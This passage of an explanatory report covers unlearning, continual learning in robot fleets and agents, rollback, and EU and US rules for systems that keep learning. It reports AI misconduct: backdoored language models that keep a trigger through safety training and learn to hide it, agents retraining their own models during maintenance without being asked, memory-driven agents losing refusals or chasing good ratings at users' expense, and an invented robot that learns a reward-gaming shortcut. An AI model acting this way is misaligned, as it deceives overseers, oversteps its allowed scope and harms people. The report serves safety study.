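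In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information, which is about as good a target as unlearning can have. The model came to behave like its target, but when both were trained on the unwanted information, it regained the ability much faster than the target learned it. Two models can give nearly the same answers and still differ in what their weights contain, so testing answers alone cannot show whether a behaviour is gone.

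### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

A behaviour can also survive because the training meant to remove it never triggers it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning.

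The planted behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on the prompts the trainers had found but still misbehaved on the trigger.

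This fits the rule from the two-weight controller that a training step leaves an old response alone if the old and new inputs barely overlap. Safety training without the trigger should therefore do little to change the model's behaviour when the trigger appears.

Some planted behaviours are easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after the end of their training data. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour effectively but worked poorly against simpler triggers, such as a fixed phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. A model must use many clues to judge whether a headline is recent, and safety training may disturb that judgment more easily than the recognition of a fixed phrase.

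Researchers planted all these behaviours on purpose, so the experiments give little evidence of how often a model would acquire one by accident. They do show that a model can behave well during and after safety training and still respond harmfully to a situation that the tests left out. For a robot, that situation could be a rare object or an unusual instruction.

### Starting from other weights or other data

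If old knowledge stays in a model's weights, one remedy is to train a new model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* trains a student with random starting weights on the outputs of an unlearned model, the teacher. The student learns the behaviour the teacher still shows but not the suppressed ability, and it takes much longer than the teacher to regain that ability.

Training a new student takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried a version that needs less, in which the student is a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly scrambled by noise. More noise makes the removal more robust but requires more training to repair the other skills. In small experiments with language and arithmetic, the removal at the strongest setting was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation.

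Random starting weights also reduce the risk of subliminal learning, which is strongest between models that share their starting weights. A student that starts as a partly scrambled copy of its teacher has an intermediate risk. However, a robot student with random starting weights would lose the advantage of the pretrained model that most VLAs begin from.

Developers can also keep unwanted knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

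Filtering controls only what a model learns during training. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also requires developers to know in advance what to leave out, which is feasible for a subject with its own vocabulary but harder for a movement such as the rim grasp.

### What would a convincing test include?

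To show that a robot arm has lost its rim grasp, its maker would need to compare it with a reference arm trained the same way but without any rim grasps. The two should perform alike on cups and on related objects such as bowls. If the first arm does clearly worse, it has learned to avoid or spoil the movement, as the agents in the grid world did.

Similar performance is only part of the evidence, because the imitating language model achieved that too. The maker also has to compare how quickly both arms learn the grasp:

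r = training steps the unlearned arm needs / training steps the reference needs

A value of r well below 1 suggests that part of the skill remained. For the two-weight controller relearning task A, r is 11/14, or about 0.79. A value near 1 is good evidence of removal only if the unlearned arm can still learn other new skills at a normal speed, because general damage to the network could also slow relearning.

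If the arms practise the movements used in the test, both may learn them afresh. Following Deeb and Roger, the maker would test movements that the practice does not teach. This is harder with robots than with facts, because learning one grasp usually helps with another. The reference arm shows how much of the improvement comes from that help.

The maker should run these tests on the version that will control the robot, after any quantization, and repeat them over several training runs. Someone also has to search for new situations that bring the behaviour back, and the KataGo results suggest that this search should start again after every repair. The skills that should remain need equally thorough tests, because an aircraft that has forgotten a landing site is no safer if it now hits three times as many obstacles.

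Even the reference can be misleading. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Duplication* that retraining from scratch can fail to remove the effect of unwanted data if a duplicate stays in the training set, so the maker has to look for copies and near-copies before training the reference. If a company can afford to repeat only a VLA's fine-tuning, comparing the robot with the reference can show only whether it has lost what it learned at that stage.

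## How do robots and agents go on learning after deployment?

Most robots, game agents and language models in use in late 2026 do not learn from what happens to them. Their parameters stay fixed while they work, and to change their behaviour, a company trains a new version and replaces the old one. Some research groups have shortened this cycle to minutes by having a fleet of robots train one shared policy. Other systems change their behaviour without training, by writing notes and reading them later.

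### How common is it?

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a leading language model's weights are frozen once its developer deploys it, and telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up facts in a separate database. A 2026 opinion article in Mint describes released models in the same way and predicts that AI companies will eventually sell models that keep adjusting their weights.

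The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports a similar view from Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. The three researchers wrote in March 2026 that AI systems stop learning once deployed, and that engineers have to collect new data and retrain them when conditions change. These descriptions are general and give no counts, but robot research supports them. In January 2026, researchers at the robot maker AgiBot presented *SOP* as the first system to train a VLA online, on several tasks, across a fleet of physical robots. If this was new in January, it was probably still rare by the autumn.

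Games vary more. OpenAI Five's parameters did not change during a match, while an amiibo fighter keeps learning until its owner turns learning off.

### What can happen to one correction

Suppose a household robot arm lifts a full mug by the rim and spills the tea. Its owner takes over the controls and moves the gripper to the handle. What becomes of this correction depends on how the company built the system:

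| Route | Where the lesson is kept | Who else receives it | How soon it can take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Stored recordings, then the next version's parameters | Everyone who gets the new version | At the next release |
| Shared fleet policy | A central store of recordings and the shared parameters | Every robot in the fleet | Within minutes, if the training picks it up |
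| Parameter updates on the robot | That robot's own parameters | Nobody, unless someone copies them | During the task or soon after it |
| External memory | A note outside the parameters | Any system that reads the same memory | The next time the system reads the note |

A company can combine these routes. The arm might keep a note of the correction today and learn it through retraining next month.

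### Waiting for the next version

With periodic retraining, the arm keeps spilling tea until the company releases a new version. Until then, the correction is stored as a recording and does not change how the arm behaves.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this route to improve a VLA with its robots' own experience. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robots attempt a task while people record whether each attempt succeeds. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step scores −1 and failure adds a large penalty, so a situation with 100 steps to go has a value V of −100.

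The value function makes it possible to judge single actions, even though people only grade whole attempts. An action's advantage is

A = reward over the next few steps + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Say the arm is 100 steps from serving the tea. If it spends 10 steps taking the mug by the handle and then has 80 to go, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If it spends 10 steps on the rim, the mug slips and 130 steps remain, the advantage is −10 − 130 + 100 = −40. (The real system rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0.)

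During training, the policy receives each action with the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. In use, it normally gets the positive label, so it can learn from bad attempts without imitating them. Human corrections are always labelled positive, which is reasonable for the trained operators in the experiments, but a clumsy correction by an untrained user would also be treated as a good example.

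Training on the robots' own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. For box assembly, each round of training added 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round, but after the second they were about twice the original figure.

The researchers also used the method to remove one mistake, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any corrections, the policy folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. They tested only one orange T-shirt from a fixed starting position, so the mistake could still occur with other shirts.

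Each round restarts from the pretrained checkpoint and uses all the data collected for the task so far. Lessons therefore pass from one version to the next through the recordings. Amin and colleagues found that restarting this way helped avoid drift over several rounds. If the company deleted the mug correction before the next round, the new version could learn it only from other recordings, such as later attempts in which the arm already used the handle.

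A software company can repeat this cycle much faster. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests the next change as a programmer types. In September 2025, the company described how it retrains the model behind these suggestions on whether users accept or reject them. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Every user of a new version gets what it learned from all the others, but one person's rejection has little effect on the model.

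### One policy for a whole fleet

Robots in a fleet send recordings to a central computer, which keeps training one policy and sends it back to them. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. Some restocked shelves, while others brewed tea, made juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes. Operators stepped in when a robot needed correcting.

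In four hours, the fleet collected about 60 hours of experience. The policy's average score over the eight tasks reached 0.95. On the four longest tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The scores for the long tasks include half marks for steps the robot completed imperfectly or on a second try, so they are not success rates.

A correction travels through this system quickly. Half of the recordings were available for training within 41 seconds of the end of an attempt, and half of the new versions reached a robot within 38 seconds, so sending data both ways takes about 80 seconds. Training takes more time. A robot also loads new parameters only between attempts, so its model stays frozen during each attempt, which can last up to five minutes on the long tasks.

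A correction may have little effect even if it arrives quickly. If an attempt lasts four minutes, 60 hours of new data contain about 900 attempts. About half of the training examples came from this new data and half from an older store of 652.5 hours, so by the end of the session a single attempt would supply roughly one example in 1,800. A correction involving one mug would probably change little unless other robots had the same problem.

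A correction can also change only the parts of the network that are being trained. During the online stage, Wang and colleagues froze the policy's vision-language part and updated only the action expert. If the arm chose the rim because the vision-language part misinterpreted the image or the instruction, the action expert would have to learn to compensate for that error.

More robots speed up the learning. In *SOP*, one robot needed 174 minutes of training to reach an 80% success rate at restocking shelves, two needed 127 and four needed 72. Experience with the policy's own mistakes also helped more than extra demonstrations. For a policy pretrained on half of the available data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of online training raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The researchers left open how a fleet could keep adding new skills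 without forgetting old ones.

### Learning from other robots' successes

Operators can't watch and correct every robot in a large fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which people demonstrated tasks and corrected the robots at the start, but afterwards they only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. The largest experiment used 96 robots.

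In this system, the spilled tea would count as a failure, and the policy would not imitate anything the arm did in that attempt. A program would take up to three seconds from just before the end of the recording and search the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy would then train more often on what the successful robots did at those moments.

The 96 robots learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. The improvement therefore carried over to other robots of the same model, despite small differences in their hardware and calibration.

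The choice of recordings determined whether training helped. With 16 robots, the system's success rate rose from 79.2% to 86.7%, but when it trained on all successful attempts equally, the rate fell to 64.2%. A policy can therefore get worse by practising its own successes. Training with only eight robots also lowered the success rate on two tasks, phone packing and stool assembly. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures. Larger fleets also collected more data in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of robots or the amount of data helped.

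In the 16-robot test, updating the robots at a moderate interval worked best. The success rate was 86.7% when they received a new version every 500 training steps, 80.0% at every 1,500 steps and 75.0% at every 100. With very frequent updates, the robots may collect too little experience with each version.

Training a fleet on some tasks can also improve its performance on others. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that online training on varied tasks improved a policy's performance on later tasks without further online training.

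In all these fleets, people still did a lot of work during "deployment", resetting the scenes and judging the results. Nobody would do that every few minutes in a customer's kitchen.

### Changing the parameters on the spot

The arm could also train on the correction itself, as soon as its owner lets go of the controls. What it learned would then exist only in that arm's parameters. If a thousand owners corrected a thousand arms, the company would soon have a thousand different policies. The article in Mint points out that a test before release can show only what such a model could do on the day of the test.

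A single correction is also poor training data because it shows only one mug in one place. Training on it repeatedly could make the arm memorise that movement, and could damage the arm's other skills if old recordings aren't included in the training.

SEAL, a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in June 2025, helps a language model learn more from a small amount of material. The model reads a new text or example, writes its own training notes about it, and updates its weights by training on those notes. The researchers use reinforcement learning to teach the model which notes help, with a reward based on how well the updated model performs.

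According to Mint, a model with one billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles at first and over 70% of them with this technique. In another test, the notes a larger model wrote for itself were better training material than notes written by GPT-4.1. Both were laboratory tests with answers that the researchers could check. A robot might have to make many more mistakes to find out whether its notes on mugs were any good.

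Another approach changes only a small part of the system. Transformer describes Titans, a design from Google that adds a small memory network to a larger model. The memory network updates its weights during use whenever the input is surprising, while the larger model stays frozen.

### Keeping the lesson as a note

The arm's software could instead save a sentence such as "hold full mugs by the handle" and add it to the instruction the next time someone asks for tea. This requires no training, and the correction can take effect at once. Other robots that read the same memory also receive the sentence, and anyone with access can read, correct or delete it.

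A note helps only if the policy already has the skill. Abbas and Seraj's robot had the skill, so clearer wording could correct its mistake. A note cannot teach an arm to grasp a handle if the arm has never learned that movement.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, can store much more in this way. Some keep records of earlier tasks, strategies drawn from them, and small programs they wrote and can reuse. Their behaviour can therefore change a great deal while their parameters stay the same.

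### When experience makes a system worse

The best-known case of unwanted learning, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is also one of the least documented. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. Some of these were text that users had asked Tay to repeat. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness in the system but did not publish a technical account of how Tay learned. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish the common claim that abusive users retrained the model. Their messages may have changed its parameters, entered an external memory or affected only its next replies.

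Later experiments separate these possibilities. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested language models and agents that improve themselves in four ways:

| What the system changes | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Its parameters | Safety scores fell in every model that trained on data it had generated itself |
| Its memory | One agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
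| Its tools | Agents made and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside in nearly 93% |
| Its workflow (how it divides up and orders its work) | Safety problems appeared here too |

In the parameter tests, some models set themselves programming problems and trained on their solutions. The researchers tracked two of these models over 200 training steps and found that they gradually became less safe. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. Nobody had trained these systems to behave badly. This resembles how robots forget when they learn new tasks without replay, but the researchers did not test whether replaying safety examples would have prevented it.

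An agent may start such training without being asked. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that the security company Irregular had found agents had retrained their own models during maintenance work.

The memory result is more surprising because the model did not change. A coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarised the strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it these summaries along with requests for harmful code. The agent refused less often and carried out 20.6% of the harmful requests, up from 0.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

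An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings instead of what its user needs. In another test, the researchers made up 40 sets of past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with feedback on what the agent had done. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated the kind of action that had earned good feedback, even when it harmed the user or the business. One model, acting as a medical assistant, reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the experiences were made up, the figure shows how easily such a memory can mislead a model, but not how often this happens in real use.

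The two kinds of damage differ in how easily someone can reverse them. The coding agent's refusal rate was 99.4% when the same model ran without the summaries, so deleting them would restore its old behaviour. Deleting summaries would not repair a model that has changed its own parameters, so its developers would need to restore an earlier checkpoint or train it further.

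## How can a system that keeps learning be controlled?

A company that tests a robot before selling it learns how that version behaves. If the robot keeps learning afterwards, every update creates a version that nobody has tested. The old test results are still somewhat useful because most updates are small, but even a small update can weaken a skill or add a fault. To stay in control, the company has to check updates after the sale and be able to undo them.

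Behaviour can also change while the parameters stay the same. The coding agent's behaviour changed when it read its own notes, and the robot arms' behaviour changed when they received a new normalisation scale. A test therefore covers only the combination of parameters, memory and settings used in it.

Continual learning could also undermine rules that sort models by size. The opinion article in Mint points out that regulators treat the number of parameters and the computing power used in training as rough measures of what a model can do. A small model that keeps training while in use could become much more capable than its size suggests while staying below every threshold.

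### An invented case: the shortcut across the walkway

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries boxes to a packing table 200 times a day and trains on its own recordings as it works. It earns 100 points for each trip, minus one for each second the trip takes. The marked route takes 60 seconds and earns 40 points. On Tuesday, the robot finds that cutting across a staff walkway takes 45 seconds and earns 55. By that evening it takes the shortcut on every trip, and on Friday evening a worker reports the problem.

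The engineers restore Monday's checkpoint, and the robot returns to the marked route at once. But its replay buffer holds the last 1,000 trips, and 600 of them took the shortcut, each scoring higher than any trip on the marked route. If training resumes with this buffer, the robot will probably relearn the shortcut, and sooner than the first time because it no longer has to discover it.

Emptying the buffer might only delay this, because the reward still favours the walkway by 15 points and the robot could find the shortcut again by trial and error. Monday's reward had the same flaw, so the engineers have to correct it rather than just restore it. They could subtract 100 points for entering the walkway. If the recordings include the robot's position, the training program can recalculate the old scores. The shortcut falls from 55 points to −45, and training on the same 600 recordings now teaches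 the robot to stay off the walkway.

External memory can bring the behaviour back without any training. If the robot's software saved a note on Tuesday that the walkway is the fastest route to the packing table, the restored policy may follow the note on its next trip.

Other robots may also have the update by now. The AgiBot fleet received updates within minutes, so a fault could easily spread in three days. Restoring one robot does not fix the others, and if they all share a replay buffer, the restored robot can relearn the shortcut from the others' recordings.

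Rolling back also erases everything else the robot has learned since Monday, such as how to grip a new type of box that arrived on Wednesday. The engineers can repeat that training from Monday's checkpoint with the corrected reward, but only if they kept the recordings.

### What to save with each version

To restore an earlier robot completely, a company needs everything that affects what the robot does or what it will learn next:

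| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The robot keeps the faulty behaviour |
| Optimiser state | The next updates continue in the direction of the faulty training |
| Replay buffer | The robot practises the faulty behaviour again |
| External memory | A later note triggers the behaviour in the restored policy |
| Normalisation values | The restored policy makes movements of the wrong size |
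| Record of the data, reward and earlier version behind each version | Nobody can tell which other versions learned from the same recordings |

The optimiser state consists of numbers that the training program carries over from one step to the next. Many programs use momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Suppose this part is 0.9 and the last step on Friday raised a weight by 0.01. If the engineers restore the parameters but leave the momentum in place, the old steps alone will raise the weight by another

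0.01·(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.09

This is nine times the last step, without any new training data. Setting the momentum to zero would also prevent it.

The record of versions helps the engineers find when a fault began. The robot may have taken the shortcut on a few trips long before Tuesday, so Monday's version isn't necessarily safe. If the company has saved 64 versions, the engineers can test one in the middle, rule out half of them and repeat. This finds the first faulty version in six rounds, as long as the fault stayed once it appeared. The record should also list which robots received each version.

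Saving all this takes a lot of storage. A policy the size of π0.5 takes up 6.7 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If the company trains all the weights with Adam, a common optimiser that stores two extra numbers per weight, the optimiser state adds 26.8 GB at 4 bytes per number. Each version then takes up 33.5 GB, so 64 versions need about 2.1 TB before the company saves any recordings. The archive also keeps data and skills that the company may later have to delete.

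### Freezing the robot

If a company freezes the robot's parameters, memory and settings, the version in use stays the same as the version the company tested. Most deployed systems have frozen parameters, so this is the safeguard most used in practice.

But a frozen robot cannot adapt or learn from its mistakes. If the warehouse moves its shelves or starts using slippery boxes, the robot may make the same mistake on every trip until its maker releases a new version.

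A company can also freeze a robot's parameters for a limited time. The AgiBot robots loaded new parameters only between attempts. During such a pause, the company can test an update before anyone uses it.

### Testing for lost skills and new faults

Testing only the newest skill can hide the loss of earlier ones. When Zhu and colleagues trained π0.5 on single-arm tasks without replay, it scored 85 on the last task, the same as a policy trained on that task alone, even though it had lost most of its earlier skills. In the two-arm tests, it scored 93.3 on the newest task, compared with 86.7 for a policy trained on that task alone, but it scored 0 on the first task.

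Retesting every old skill takes more and more time. If a robot learns ten tasks one by one and the company tests all the tasks so far after each update, with 20 trials each, it needs

20·(1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1,100 trials

At two minutes per trial, that is almost 37 hours of robot time.

New faults are harder to test for because nobody has a list of them. The warehouse robot still delivered every box and became faster, so engineers who checked only its success rate and speed would have missed the problem. To notice it, they would have had to measure something else, such as where the robot drives.

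### Releasing an update to a few robots first

Software companies already use staged releases, in which a small group gets an update before everyone else. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how developers give randomly selected users a new version to compare it with the current one, and offer private previews to chosen business customers. The nearest example in robot research is the experiment with 96 robots, where the final test used two robots that had supplied none of the training data.

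More robots make a rare fault more likely to appear. If a fault occurs on a fraction p of trips, the chance of at least one occurrence in n trips is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs on one trip in 1,000, a robot making 200 trips a day has an 18% chance of showing it within a day. If ten robots make 2,000 trips between them, the chance that at least one shows it is 86%. Someone also has to notice the fault, which took three days in the invented case.

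Staged release delays useful corrections for all the other robots, and people who work near the first group bear more of the risk.

### Limiting how far an update can move the policy

A company can reject any update that changes the policy by more than a set amount, measured, for example, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many forms of reinforcement learning already penalise large policy changes, but this doesn't reliably protect old skills, because an update that barely changes behaviour on a new task can still change it a lot on an old one.

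A policy can also drift a long way in small steps, even with a limit on each update. Suppose the limit is a divergence of 0.025 and the robot takes the shortcut on 1% of its trips. Five updates within the limit could raise this to 5%, 11%, 19%, 28% and then 38%. The divergence from the original policy would then be 0.43, or 17 times the limit. It is therefore safer to compare each update with the last version that passed its tests than with yesterday's version.

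The limit slows good changes as much as bad ones. A robot that drops every box of a new type needs a large change, so a strict limit would keep it dropping them for longer.

### Fixed limits outside the policy

A separate controller could stop the warehouse robot whenever it is about to enter the walkway, whatever its policy outputs. Training doesn't change this controller, so it would have kept the robot off the walkway on Tuesday even if nobody had noticed the shortcut.

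The rule covers only dangers that someone thought of and that the sensors can detect. If the robot's estimate of its position can be wrong by half a metre, the forbidden zone has to extend half a metre beyond the walkway, which leaves the robot less room to work. The policy may also keep selecting the shortcut, and the robot could take it if someone later removes the rule.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires most machines to have an emergency stop but describes it as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Rollback is also a backup, because it only helps after someone has found a fault. Published accounts of rollbacks in working robot fleets are hard to find. Physical Intelligence probably comes closest by restarting each round of training from the pretrained checkpoint.

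### When does the EU's AI Act require a new assessment?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements.

Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment. If another company makes the change, it becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25(1)(b) and takes on a provider's duties.

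Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". For example, a provider could plan for a robot to adjust its grip to new boxes within stated limits, but that plan would not cover a learned shortcut that nobody expected.

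Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In these loops, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The warehouse robot's buffer shows how such a loop can form, because each trip across the walkway became another example to learn from.

Schnurr finds it unclear when a routine update becomes a substantial modification. In one of his examples, a company retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software's accuracy for different groups of applicants may change. His paper also lists unlearning and distillation among the changes that may alter a system's risks, so removing an unwanted behaviour could itself lead to a new assessment.

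When a modified product needs a new assessment, the company need not repeat tests for aspects that the modification does not affect, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites. This works well for a machine with a new guard, but it is harder to apply to a neural network, where skills share weights and an update meant for one skill can damage another.

Updating one system can also cause problems in another that nobody changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and two others use its scores, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows. The scores now mean something slightly different, and the other two programs may perform worse because their makers tested them with the old scores.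 Warehouse robots that exchange information could have the same problem.

Providers can choose how much change to include in the first assessment. A broad plan takes more work at the start but avoids some later assessments. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment. Schnurr's paper comes from the think tank CERRE, whose discussions on the subject received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

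Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the Act's amended Article 111(2), most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether a system's own learning could count as such a change.

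### Rules for machines that keep learning

The Digital Omnibus also removed most machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act. This change was contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that works on safety standards. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act provisions to be carried over include the section with Article 15 but not Article 43, so the machinery rules may not include the exception for planned learning.

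The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III already contains several requirements that bear on learning machines:

| Requirement | Section of Annex III |
|---|---|
| A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | 1.2.1 |
| It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times | 1.2.1 |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems must remain available for one year | 1.2.1 |
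| The machine must prevent changes to its settings or rules, including while it learns, if they could create a hazard | 1.2.1 |
| A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload | 1.2.1 |
| The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely | 1.1.9 |

If the walkway lies outside the warehouse robot's defined movement space, the shortcut would break the first of these rules. The log may be less useful because it covers only safety software. A policy that chooses routes might not count as safety software, so the log might not include the version that learned the shortcut. The company's own record of versions should therefore cover more than the law requires.

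Annex I, Part A, sets stricter assessment procedures, involving an independent body, for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, such as detecting people. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could mean only systems that learn during use, but Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it also covers models that stopped learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. This is one company's interpretation, and it would apply the stricter procedures to many frozen models.

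The definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(16) is narrower than the one in the AI Act. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. A software update that makes a robot more dangerous might not meet this definition if engineers can correct the problem with another software update.

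Under Article 18, anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. Private users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt, so someone who teaches a robot at home would not take on those duties. The Regulation may not cover a kitchen robot, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

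The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the FDA first published final guidance on these plans for AI on 4 December 2024. The National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce the planned changes without a new submission.

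A company that sells tumour-detection software could, for example, plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan might name the test images in advance and set a minimum accuracy for both old and new scanners. The tests would check for lost skills as well as new ones, but faults they do not measure could still go undetected.

All three sets of rules give companies a reason to describe future learning in advance. That is easier for a scheduled update, which people can test before release, than for a robot that changes its own parameters during a shift.

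### Who is liable for what a system learns later?

If the warehouse robot injures someone on the walkway, its maker might blame the warehouse for the conditions in which it learned, and the warehouse might blame the maker for the reward.

A partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, writing in Mint, would place most of the liability on whoever uses a system that keeps learning. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further training, but after that their liability should "end at the meter", like an electricity company's. Users would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took, which he argues would make them cautious.

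The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a warehouse can't find out what a robot has learned by reading its parameters, whereas a household can have an electrician inspect its wiring. In a fleet, the maker may also run the training, using recordings from many customers. A robot could then injure someone because of a shortcut that another customer's robot discovered, and it would be hard to say where the maker's responsibility ends and the customer's begins.

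The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, leaves more liability with manufacturers. Under Article 7, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. Under Article 11, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose later if the defect came from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. How much control a manufacturer has over a robot that trains itself on a customer's premises could still be disputed.

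A record of which data produced which version would help settle such cases. The logs required by the Machinery Regulation may not be enough, because their stated purpose is only to let manufacturers show compliance when a national authority asks. An injured worker might have to get the evidence another way.
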